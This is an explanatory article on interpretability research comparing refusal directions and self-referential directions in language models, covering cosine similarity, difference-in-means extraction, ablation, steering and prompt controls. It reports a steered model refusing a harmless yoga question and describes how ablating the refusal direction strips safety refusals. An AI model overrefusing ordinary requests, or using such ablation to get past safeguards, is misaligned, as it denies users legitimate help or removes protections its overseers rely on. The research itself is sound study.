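# Refusal directions and self-referential directions in language models: measuring their overlap, and what cosine similarity can show

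## What is a direction in a language model, and why compare refusal with self-reference?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Between input and output, the network works entirely with lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, look for patterns in these numbers. They have often found that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Refusal, the behaviour of a chat model that declines a request, has at least one such direction. Researchers have also extracted directions from text in which a model describes itself. Several studies from 2026 measure the angle between these two kinds of direction and draw conclusions from it.

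### Activations, directions and angles

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer computes an update from this vector and, through a mechanism called attention, the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Since layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them adds the opposite.

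The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts are directions in this space, and that the more strongly a concept is present, the further the vector extends along that concept's direction. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a forum post on research into Claude 3 Sonnet, the superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Both remain hypotheses. If the second is right, nearly perpendicular pairs of directions should be very common inside any model.

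Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A residual stream with only three dimensions could contain the vectors *r* = (3, 4, 0) and *s* = (4, −2, 4). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×(−2) + 0×4 = 4. Their lengths are 5 and 6, so the cosine is 4/30, or about 0.13, and the angle between them is about 82°. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine, because length cancels out, so researchers usually scale a direction to length one.

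| Cosine | Angle | Share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% |
| 0.2 | 78° | 4% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 1% |
| 0 | 90° | 0% |
| −0.5 | 120° | 25%, pointing the opposite way |

Cosine similarity does not change evenly with angle, so the same result can give different impressions depending on which is reported. A cosine of 0.2 suggests some overlap, but the equivalent angle of about 78° sounds close to a right angle.

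### How a refusal direction is found

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts the next token, into a chat model by further training (fine-tuning) that teaches it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked how the finished model represents the second habit. Their method was the difference-in-means, which others had already used for concepts such as truth and sentiment:

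1. Collect two groups of prompts, here harmful and harmless instructions. Together they form the contrast set.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Arditi and colleagues used positions just after the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request and has not yet begun its answer.
3. Average the recorded vectors within each group.
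4. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the harmful prompts average (5, 5, 2) and the harmless prompts average (2, 1, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), the vector *r* from above, which becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) when scaled to length one. The third number is zero because it is the same in both groups. Subtracting is useful because it cancels whatever the groups share, such as language or format. But it keeps every difference between them, including any the researcher didn't have in mind.

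A vector that separates two groups of prompts need not have any influence on what the model does, so Arditi and colleagues tested theirs with two interventions. In steering, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Added to the harmless average, *r* gives (2, 1, 2) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 5, 2), which is the harmful average. In ablation, the researcher removes whatever part of the residual stream lies along the direction. For a vector *x* and a direction *r̂* of length one,

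$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

The harmful average has a component of 7 along *r̂*, and the harmless average has a component of 2. Removing these components leaves the same vector, (0.8, −0.6, 2), for both averages.

Arditi and colleagues applied both tests to 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablation sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. Steering increased refusal of harmless requests. When steered, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga might be dangerous. The researchers concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in each model, although later studies report several refusal directions within one model.

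Arditi and colleagues also tested the base models behind four of their chat models. Harmful prompts activated the refusal direction there and harmless prompts did not, even though base models do not refuse anything. Fine-tuning seems to have attached refusal to an existing representation. They therefore warn that the name "refusal direction" describes the vector's function, and that the vector may encode "harm" or "danger". Its cosine similarity with another vector, such as a self-referential direction, could reflect harm as much as refusal.

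Ablating the refusal direction barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 3 model's score fell by 2.3 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes topics close to refusal, such as conspiracies and stereotypes.

When asked which of five requests it should accept, the altered Llama 3 8B gave the same answers as the original model, although its behaviour had changed, and the reasons it gave made little sense. This is one example from one model, but it is an early hint that a model's refusals can change without a matching change in how it describes them.

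### Reading a concept and controlling it

Extracting a direction and then intervening on it is called representation engineering, a term from Zou, Phan and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023). The method starts from activity across the whole population of neurons, which the paper contrasts with starting from single neurons and the circuits between them. It consists of reading and control. To locate a concept in the activations, the reading step, a researcher designs prompts that bring the concept out, records the activations, and fits a linear model to them. Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which paired activations differ most, and they list the difference between group means as an alternative. Control changes the activations, and its basic operations include steering and ablation. A later survey, *Representation Engineering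 for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps the same division between reading and control.

Zou and colleagues warn that a vector which reads a concept well may not control it, and that successful control is the better reason for trust, because the evidence is causal. They sort the possible experiments into four kinds:

- correlation, in which the direction predicts whether the concept is present;
- manipulation, in which stimulating or suppressing the activity changes behaviour;
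- termination, in which removing the activity harms performance, which points to necessity;
- recovery, in which the researcher removes the concept completely, puts the activity back, and sees performance return, which points to sufficiency.

Ablating the refusal direction is a termination experiment, and adding it to the model's activations on harmless prompts is a manipulation experiment. Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but by the stricter standard of Zou and colleagues, showing sufficiency would require a recovery experiment. The cosine between two directions compares the results of two readings of the model. Computing it requires no intervention on the model, and it fits none of the four kinds of experiment that Zou and colleagues describe.

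### Self-reference and reports of experience

Interest in the self-referential direction comes largely from experiments on what models say about themselves. Most chat models deny having experiences when a user asks. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that a simple prompt can change this answer. The prompt tells the model to focus on its own focusing, stay with the present state, and keep feeding its output back into its input, without mentioning consciousness or experience. After the model has continued for a while, they ask it a fixed question about what, if anything, the direct subjective experience is in the current state of the interaction. A second language model then classifies whether the reply reports an experience.

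Three controls ended with the same question. In the history control, the model wrote about the Roman empire, building on its own earlier output in a similar loop. In the conceptual control, it generated ideas about consciousness. In the zero-shot control, it received only the question. Each of seven models completed 50 trials per condition. After the self-referential prompt, both GPT models (4o and 4.1) and all three Claude models (3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 4 Opus) reported experience in every trial. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66%. In the controls, the models other than Claude 4 Opus made no such reports, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2% of conceptual trials.

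The contrast is nearly as sharp as possible for six of the seven models, and the effect held under four rewordings of the prompt. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, produced reports of experience in 82% of history trials, 22% of conceptual trials and every zero-shot trial, so the self-referential prompt could not raise the rate above that of the bare question. Berg and colleagues suggest that explicit talk of consciousness triggers a trained disclaimer in this model, and that the other prompts avoid triggering it. The bar for a positive classification was low, since the judging model was instructed to accept a minimal description of an experiential state.

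Those results concern only outputs, because the models' developers do not release their internals. To study internal activations, Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They suppressed or amplified features related to deception and roleplay while the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether it was conscious. Perhaps surprisingly, suppression produced more claims of consciousness than amplification did. After the self-referential prompt, the model affirmed consciousness in 96% of trials under suppression and 16% under amplification, with 50 trials for each. It never did so after the three control prompts, in either setting.

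On TruthfulQA, the model answered 44% of questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, which fits the view that the features relate to honesty in general. Berg and colleagues also checked whether suppressing the features simply weakened the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train models on human ratings of their answers. This training discourages both claims of consciousness and harmful content, so weakening it should have increased harmful content as well. They tested prompts on violence, toxicity, sex, politics and self-harm, scored the replies from 1 to 5, and saw no systematic effect. Under suppression, the average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.35.

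This result is the study's closest evidence about refusal. It suggests that refusal and self-reference are separate, because an intervention that increased claims of experience did not lead the model to produce harmful content. The evidence is weak, though, because each domain had only 20 trials and the average toxicity score rose from 1.00 under suppression to 2.05 under amplification. A score already at the bottom of the scale also cannot show whether a model has become slightly more likely to refuse.

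Researchers dispute what the reports mean. Berg and colleagues reason that if claims of experience were roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should produce more of them. Since it produced fewer, they suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies experience. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) considers an alternative that Berg and colleagues list among their limitations. A model can reproduce the way people write about their inner lives without representing this as pretence. In that case, deception features have nothing to act on, and suppressing them proves little about sincerity. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (2026), Kaiser and Enderby asked open models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness and trained classifiers on the activations to detect what the models "believe". The models consistently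 denied sentience, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. AE Studio, where Berg and colleagues work, states on its project page that their study does not demonstrate consciousness in current models.

### Two questions about refusal and self-report

This raises the question of whether safety training suppresses what models report about themselves, which can be asked without taking a view on machine consciousness. DeTure's *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measures how often 115 models deny having experiences or preferences, and attributes the denials to training. It adds that if a model's reports about its preferences are unreliable, there is little reason to trust its reports about its intentions. If the mechanism that produces refusals also produced these denials, the refusal and self-reference directions should be related.

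A second, more practical question is whether changing one behaviour disturbs the other. Developers often adjust refusal, and researchers who steer a model's self-description want to know whether they have also weakened a safeguard.

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) ablated the refusal direction in three small models and measured how far the models attribute a mind to themselves. The average rating rose from 2.17 to 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 10. They treat the ablated model as a stand-in for one without safety training, and conclude that safety training suppresses self-attribution. That is a large inference, because a model with one direction removed is not the same as a model that never had the training. The ablated models also attributed more of a mind to chatbots, animals and technological objects,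 while their ratings for humans did not change significantly.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) describes the suppression as an unintended result of training against malicious use. In support, it notes that questions about an AI's own feelings or consciousness are extremely rare among the prompts used to find the ablated direction. This is evidence that the direction wasn't a filter for talk of machine minds from the start, but it doesn't show what the developers' own training data contained.

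Other work finds that ablating the refusal direction changes models' ability to report on their own states, sometimes improving it and sometimes worsening it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that ablation made five models better at detecting a concept that researchers had planted in their activations, while removing a random direction mostly did not. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found that ablation made models worse at distinguishing their own replies from text that someone else had inserted, though in some models removing random directions caused part of the same decline.

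Given these effects, the directions are surprisingly close to perpendicular. Kim and colleagues also measured the angle between the safety direction and a direction for claims of consciousness in Llama 3 8B. The cosine, averaged over layers, was −0.07 (94°) in the base model and −0.17 (about 100°) in the instruction-tuned model. They interpret the change as training having turned the consciousness direction against the safety direction. Even at −0.17, only 3% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026), an independent researcher, reports a cosine of 0.063 (86.4°) between refusal and a direction for self-examination in a larger Llama model. Dadfar describes the two as nearly perpendicular and adds that steering self-examination does not compromise safety, based on three harmful prompts that the steered model refused.

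The three-dimensional example shows why this reasoning is appealing. The cosine between *r* and *s* is 0.13, so ablating *r* from *s* leaves 98% of the squared length of *s*. Removing the first direction therefore hardly changes the second at that point in the network. A real model then passes the altered vector through its remaining layers, and the arithmetic does not cover what they do with it. Inferring separate mechanisms from a near-zero cosine means assuming that the removal has little effect on the second direction in those layers too.

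## Which prompts and labels define the two kinds of direction?

The cosines of 0.063 and −0.17 both come from studies of safety and self-description, but the studies defined their self-referential directions very differently. Dadfar compared a model's self-examination with its description of a lake, and Kim and colleagues compared claims of consciousness with denials. Because a difference-in-means direction keeps every difference between its two groups, its meaning depends on which groups were compared, whatever researchers call it. Researchers have used at least five contrasts for self-reference, and they also use "refusal" for several different things.

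### Five contrasts for self-reference

Dadfar derives a direction for a model examining its own processing from activations at a single word, "glint". Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten texts in response to a prompt to examine its own processing and report any "glints", meaning moments of recognition or activation. It wrote another ten about a lake at sunrise, where light glints off the water. Dadfar recorded the activation at every "glint" and subtracted the average for the lake texts from the average for the self-examinations. Because the word is the same in both groups, the subtraction cancels out its identity but leaves differences in context, which attention carries forward from the preceding text.

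Dadfar tested the direction on 20 new introspective prompts and 20 others, none of which used the original vocabulary, and it separated the two sets clearly. But the other prompts were about subjects such as how water freezes, so a direction that distinguished machines from nature would also separate them. A better test used only prompts that call for self-examination, some of which also told the model that it is pattern-matching with no inner life. The prompts without this denial activated the direction about two and a half times as strongly. Topic can't explain that difference, although the wording of the denial might.

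The preprint *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) instead contrasts questions about a model's instructions and identity, such as "What is your system prompt?", with factual questions, such as one about the speed of light. (A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.) Khindkar and Povarova fitted the direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations just before its reply began, using ten prompts per group. They acknowledge that any linear classifier can perfectly separate so few prompts in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so they treat the direction as a candidate and rely on interventions for evidence.

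These two groups differ in topic, in the word "your", and in whether the model answers. Gemma refused or deflected every question about itself in the test set and answered every factual one. A second language model classified 65% of Gemma's replies about itself as formal refusals and 35% as deflections. The "self-reference" direction therefore includes declining to answer, so some overlap with a refusal direction would be unsurprising. It also includes stock phrases. When Khindkar and Povarova amplified sparse-autoencoder features aligned with it, Gemma deflected 7 of 50 harmless questions. When asked about learning Spanish, for example, it replied that as a large language model it could not personally learn.

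A model can also recognise its own writing, even when the text says nothing about the model. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, ICLR 2025) compared texts by Llama 3 8B with texts that people wrote for the same task, mostly summaries of articles or continuations of a passage. In three of the four datasets, the model's texts were longer, and the model was using length to identify them. When the lengths were made equal, it could still tell its own texts from human ones but mostly not from those of other chat models, so Ackerman and Panickssery used human texts as the comparison group.

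To obtain the self-recognition vector, they showed the model a text and asked whether it or someone else was the author, with the answers "A" and "B" balanced across the two groups. They kept 290 pairs in which the model judged both texts correctly, and took the mean difference in activations. They then built a "nuisance" vector from simple prompts that made the model output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and words such as "I" or "She". Finally, they removed the self-recognition vector's component along the nuisance vector, using the same arithmetic as ablation but applying it to the direction instead of the residual stream.

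Adding the resulting vector could make the model claim it wrote almost any text, and subtracting it could make the model deny authorship. Ablating it reduced the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%, without affecting unrelated tasks. It had no effect on the base model, which could not recognise its own writing. When Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, the model's decision about authorship still changed, so the vector affects how the model reads a text as well as what it outputs.

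This contrast is the most carefully controlled of the five, but it still captures something besides authorship. The texts with the highest projections were cheerful and conversational, while those with the lowest were unpleasant or highly technical. Ackerman and Panickssery observe that these resemble, respectively, the outputs that training encourages and discourages. If the vector overlaps with a refusal direction, the reason could be that both are sensitive to unpleasant content.

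The assistant axis contrasts a chat model's usual character with other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted it from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters:

1. Choose 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and write five system prompts for each.
2. Have the model answer the same 240 questions under every system prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role. Collect another 1,200 from the model in its default character.
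3. Use a second language model to find the responses in which the model fully adopts the role.
4. Average the residual stream over all tokens of the response, for each role and for the default character.
5. Subtract the mean of the fully role-playing averages from the default average.

The role-playing and default responses answer the same questions, so their topics cancel out. Grammatical person need not differ much either, because the characters can say "I" just as the default assistant does. Style does differ, since a ghost or a jester talks more theatrically than an assistant. Phrases such as "as an AI" can appear only in the default responses, because the judge counted a response as fully role-playing only if the model did not mention being an AI.

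Lu and colleagues also found that conversations that push a model to reflect on its own processes move its activations away from the assistant end of the axis. A direction for self-examination might therefore point partly opposite to the assistant axis, even though both concern the model itself. There is also more than one persona direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports another persona vector whose cosine with the assistant axis is only 0.10 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model.

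The fifth contrast uses reports of experience. Kim and colleagues extracted a "consciousness vector" from states in which a model affirms or denies that it is conscious. Both sides are about the model, so subtracting one from the other should largely cancel self-reference and leave the difference between affirming and denying, along with any wording that tends to go with each. Adding the vector raised the models' average rating of their own minds from 2.17 to 7.04 out of 10, but it also raised the rating for technological objects from 1.88 to 6.82. The vector therefore seems to concern attributing minds in general. It is less likely to reflect a simple tendency to give higher ratings, because the rating for humans hardly changed (7.00 to 7.11).

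### The "as an AI" voice

Chat models often deny having experiences with a disclaimer about being a language model, so a contrast between affirming and denying can also pick up the disclaimer. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tests how far such disclaimers depend on the chat template, the fixed markers that show a model where each turn begins and ends. Eight chat models with up to 9 billion parameters received the same prompts with and without the template. On prompts that invite self-reference, the models used disclaimers in 53% of replies with the template and 36% without it. They claimed feelings or described a felt self in 1% of replies with the template and 15% without it. The weights and prompts were the same in both conditions, so a study that uses the template for only one of its groups risks extracting a direction for the template.

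Maczan also extracted two difference-in-means directions in each of three models, one for the disclaiming voice and one for the experiential voice. Each direction is the mean activation when the voice is present minus the mean when it is absent. The cosine between the two directions was between 0.17 and 0.44, whereas it should be close to −1 if the voices were opposite ends of one scale. The directions apparently share something, plausibly reference to the self. Subtracting the disclaimer direction also left the experiential voice mostly unchanged. The evidence from Qwen 2.5 7B is weaker than that from the other two models, because its experiential voice was too rare to give a clean direction and a random vector lowered its disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points.

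Contrasting "I feel" with "I have no feelings" therefore doesn't necessarily measure one quantity with a positive and a negative end. The resulting vector combines more of the voice that claims feelings with less of the voice that denies them, and either change could produce its cosine similarity with a refusal direction.

### Harm, refusal and deception

Arditi and colleagues pointed out a similar ambiguity in their own contrast set. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so harm and refusal vary together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They recorded activations in three chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template that follows it.

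At the end of the instruction, the exceptions mostly resembled other requests of the same harmfulness. A harmful request that the model went on to accept looked like a harmful request that it refused. At the end of the template, the exceptions mostly resembled requests that received the same treatment, so the accepted harmful request now looked like an accepted harmless one. Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction at each position:

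$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{inst}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{inst}}_{\text{harmless}} \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \mu^{\text{post}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{post}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

Here *μ* is an average activation, "inst" marks the last token of the instruction, and "post" marks the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.1. That value alone is weak evidence that the directions represent two different concepts, because they also come from different token positions.

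A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence that the harm and refusal directions represent different things. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No", which is also a natural way to begin a refusal. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference is hard to explain if the two directions represent the same thing. If a comparison with self-reference uses a "refusal" direction taken from the end of the instruction, that direction may mostly represent harm.

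A refusal direction also depends on the reason for the refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. For most categories, they compared requests that call for a refusal with the same pool of harmless prompts, so the differences between those directions came from the requests. In Gemma 2 9B, cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

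One of these categories, "humanizing" requests, treats the model as a person, for example by presupposing that it has a body. A direction derived from these requests is both a refusal direction and, in effect, a self-referential one. Joad and colleagues found that safety refusals formed a separate group from refusals based on the model's limits, including refusals of humanizing requests. When they ablated the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the humanizing category and three other non-safety categories. The safety direction therefore does not account for all of a model's refusals to speak as a person.

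Models also refuse questions because they lack knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals in 213 matched sets of four prompts, with a control for each kind of refusal. At every layer, the controls resembled each other more than the refusal prompts did, so similar wording is unlikely to explain any direction that the two kinds of refusal share. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examines questions that have no possible answer. Across 11 models, the direction for recognising such a question had an average cosine of 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction. A model can evidently represent a reason not to answer without using the direction that it uses for harmful requests.

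Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before replying, so researchers must also choose which tokens to average activations over. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sorted prompts by the model's behaviour, comparing those it consistently refused with those it consistently answered. For each of four models, they calculated one refusal direction from activations averaged over the template tokens between the prompt and the reasoning, and another from activations averaged over every token of the reasoning. The cosine similarity between the two directions was generally quite low.

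The prompt-level direction can only reflect the request, since the model has not written anything yet. The reasoning-level direction also reflects what the model has written, which may include remarks about the law, policy or what "I" should do. It could therefore contain more self-reference than the same model's prompt-level direction, though Yamaguchi and colleagues did not set out to test this.

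Deception directions are also relevant to safety, but they differ from refusal directions because a model can refuse honestly or deceive while giving a helpful answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that Zou and colleagues obtained vectors for truthfulness and honesty from contrasting prompts. The deception features that Berg and colleagues adjusted came from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder instead. The link between these features and claims of experience is evidence about honesty and roleplay, but it doesn't establish the angle between self-referential and refusal directions.

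### Removing the differences one at a time

One of Dadfar's two prompts asks the model to examine its own processing, and the other asks it to describe light on a lake. The prompts differ in several ways besides reference to the self. Each control prompt in the table below would replace the lake prompt and remove one of those other differences. All the control prompts keep the word "glint" so that Dadfar's method would still work.

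| Unintended difference | Control prompt that removes it |
|---|---|
| Topic: computing or nature | Examine how a search engine processes a query. Report any glints, meaning moments of recognition or activation. |
| Grammatical person: "your" appears only in the self-examination prompt | You are standing by a lake at sunrise. Describe your view, including any glints on the water. |
| Abstractness: a hidden process or a visible scene | Examine how a proof by contradiction works. Report any glints, meaning moments of recognition. |
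| Meaning of "glint": an insight or a flash of light | Describe a child solving a riddle by a lake. Include any glints, meaning moments of recognition. |
| Task: a step-by-step report or a description | Examine a sunrise over a lake step by step. Report any glints of light. |
| Boilerplate: "as an AI" may appear only in the self-examination | State that you are an AI language model, then describe a lake at sunrise, including any glints on the water. |

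No single row is enough, because each leaves most of the other differences in place. A stricter design would change both prompts. The task in one could be to examine how the language model writing the reply processes a question, and in the other to examine how a different language model does. The topic, task, level of abstraction and meaning of "glint" would then match, and neither prompt would contain "you" or "your". Berg and colleagues also avoided second-person words in their self-referential prompt. Starting both replies with the same sentence about being an AI would reduce the difference in boilerplate, but the model might still add more disclaimers to one of them.

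Kim and colleagues used a control of this kind for a related direction, one for attributing minds to animals, machines and other things. They kept the same subjects but replaced the mental attributes with physical or functional ones, such as durability. Instruction tuning had turned the original direction further against the safety direction but produced no significant change for the control, so the subjects alone don't explain the result. The control does not cover their consciousness vector, which comes from a different contrast.

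Stricter controls can remove part of the concept being studied. Ackerman and Panickssery treated the difference between "I" and "She" as a nuisance and removed it, which makes sense for a study of authorship. But if a model represents itself partly through the first person, the same control in a study of self-reference would remove part of what researchers want to measure. Researchers have to decide which differences belong to the concept, because they can't determine this from the activations.

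Unintended differences can change a cosine in either direction. Suppose that a self-referential direction *d* is the sum of two perpendicular parts, *s* with length 3 from self-reference and *t* with length 4 from topic. The length of *d* is then 5, and its cosine with a refusal direction *r* is

$$\cos(d,r) = \tfrac{3}{5}\cos(s,r) + \tfrac{4}{5}\cos(t,r)$$

If the self-referential part has a cosine of 0.5 with refusal and the topic part has a cosine of 0, the final cosine is 0.30. If the topic part instead has a cosine of −0.375, the two contributions cancel and the final cosine is 0, even though the self-referential part still overlaps with refusal. If the self-referential part has a cosine of 0 and the topic part has a cosine of 0.5, the final cosine is 0.40, all of it from topic. Differences between real prompts may not add up this neatly, but the final cosine alone is not enough to tell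 whether the prompts differed in unintended ways.

A cosine between refusal and self-reference therefore compares two contrasts, each with its own prompts, labels and token positions. Dadfar compares a direction for refusing harmful requests with self-examination minus a lake scene. Khindkar and Povarova compare harmful requests with questions about the system prompt, after subtracting the same factual questions from both. Kim and colleagues compare a safety direction with affirming consciousness minus denying it. All three could be described as comparing refusal with self-reference, but they use different contrasts, so their cosines can't show whether one study replicates or contradicts another.

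## How is the overlap computed, and which choices change the answer?

Two studies can use the same prompts and labels and still report different cosines, because researchers also choose where in the model to record activations, how to compute directions from them, and which definition of an angle to use. Some of these choices can change the result from perpendicular to nearly opposite.

### From activations to a cosine

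The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token position.
2. Run the model on both contrast sets, one for refusal and one for self-reference, and record the residual stream at that point.
3. Estimate one direction from each contrast set, using the same method for both.
4. Divide each direction by its length.
5. Take the dot product of the two results, which is their cosine.

The first step, extracting each direction, can be done at many layers and token positions. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) computes a difference in means at every layer for each of the last five token positions before the reply, which gives 160 candidate refusal directions in a 32-layer model. It then keeps the candidate that performs best in steering and ablation. The best layer for the refusal direction may not be the best for the self-referential one, so a researcher might be tempted to take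 each direction from its own best layer.

Cosine similarity can be computed between directions from different layers, because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer. But a model can represent the same concept along different directions at different layers. A low cosine between refusal at layer 10 and self-reference at layer 20 might therefore result mostly from changes between those layers, rather than from a difference between the two concepts. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that moving a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map between the two spaces, and that a matching number of dimensions is not enough. A simple check is to extract the refusal direction at both layers and compare the two versions. If their cosine is low, comparing refusal with self-reference across those layers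 is not very informative.

The choice of layer can affect the measured overlap. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for six self-related states, including whether the model is under evaluation, how much risk it perceives, and how expert its audience is. They took each direction from the layer where a classifier detected the state most accurately. In Qwen3 14B, the evaluation and perceived-risk directions both came from layer 6, and their cosine was 0.16. The audience direction came from layer 18, and its cosines with the other five were all between −0.01 and 0.02. The gap between layers may have contributed to these low values, although the audience direction might simply be unrelated to the others.

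The two contrast sets can also share a comparison group, which tends to raise the cosine. Suppose the average activations for harmful requests, questions about the model and factual questions are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Subtracting the factual average from each of the other two gives two sides of the triangle, which meet at 60°, so the cosine is 0.5 even if harm and self-reference have no special relation. Khindkar and Povarova used a shared comparison group, and so did Joad and colleagues for most of their refusal categories, whose cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Those values may partly reflect something the categories have in common, but three equally distinct groups would also produce them.

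Each concept direction has to be computed by subtracting one average from another before the directions are compared. The harmful and harmless averages in the earlier three-dimensional example, (5, 5, 2) and (2, 1, 2), have a cosine of 0.86 with each other because both contain whatever is common to all prompts. Siu and colleagues measured this kind of cosine in real models and found it unusually high in Gemma 2 27B. It measures the similarity between two groups of activations, not between two concept directions.

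If the cosine between the two directions is 0.25, adding a refusal vector of length 8 also moves the activations by 8 × 0.25 = 2 along the self-referential direction. This shift is 25% of the vector's length, though it accounts for only about 6% of the vector's squared length. Whether a shift of 2 matters depends on how much activations normally vary along the self-referential direction, which the cosine doesn't measure.

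### Four estimators

*Steering Awareness* (2025) lists nine methods for the third step, estimating a direction. The four in the table below are enough to show how the methods differ. In the formulas, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are activations from the two groups, *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the group averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

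| Estimator | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ | The step from one group's average to the other's |
| First principal component of paired differences | $v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(v \cdot (x_i^+ - x_i^-)\right)^2$ | The axis along which pairs differ most |
| Support vector machine normal | $\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\left(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\right)$ | The direction at right angles to the boundary with the widest margin |
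| Linear discriminant analysis | $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ | The direction that separates the averages best, relative to the spread within each group |

Unlike the difference in means, the principal component depends on how the researcher pairs the examples. It also has no natural sign, since *v* and −*v* fit equally well, so the sign of the final cosine is arbitrary without a rule for choosing between them. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign that gives the positive examples the higher average projection.

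A bigger problem is that standard principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding an axis. Suppose four pairs differ by (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2) and (3, −2). Their average is (3, 0), so the difference in means points along the first dimension. The formula in the table gives the same direction, (1, 0), when applied to the uncentered differences. If the software first subtracts (3, 0), only the second number still varies, and the result is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the difference in means. One variant in *EasySteer* avoids this by measuring both members of each pair from their midpoint. The two resulting vectors are opposites, so their average is already zero.

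A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. In the formula, *yᵢ* is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and *C* sets the penalty for examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Examples far from the boundary on the correct side have no effect, so adding a hundred obviously harmful prompts could leave the support vector machine's direction unchanged, while the difference in means would shift. Logistic regression, which Li and colleagues used, also uses its weights as a direction, but every example has some influence on it.

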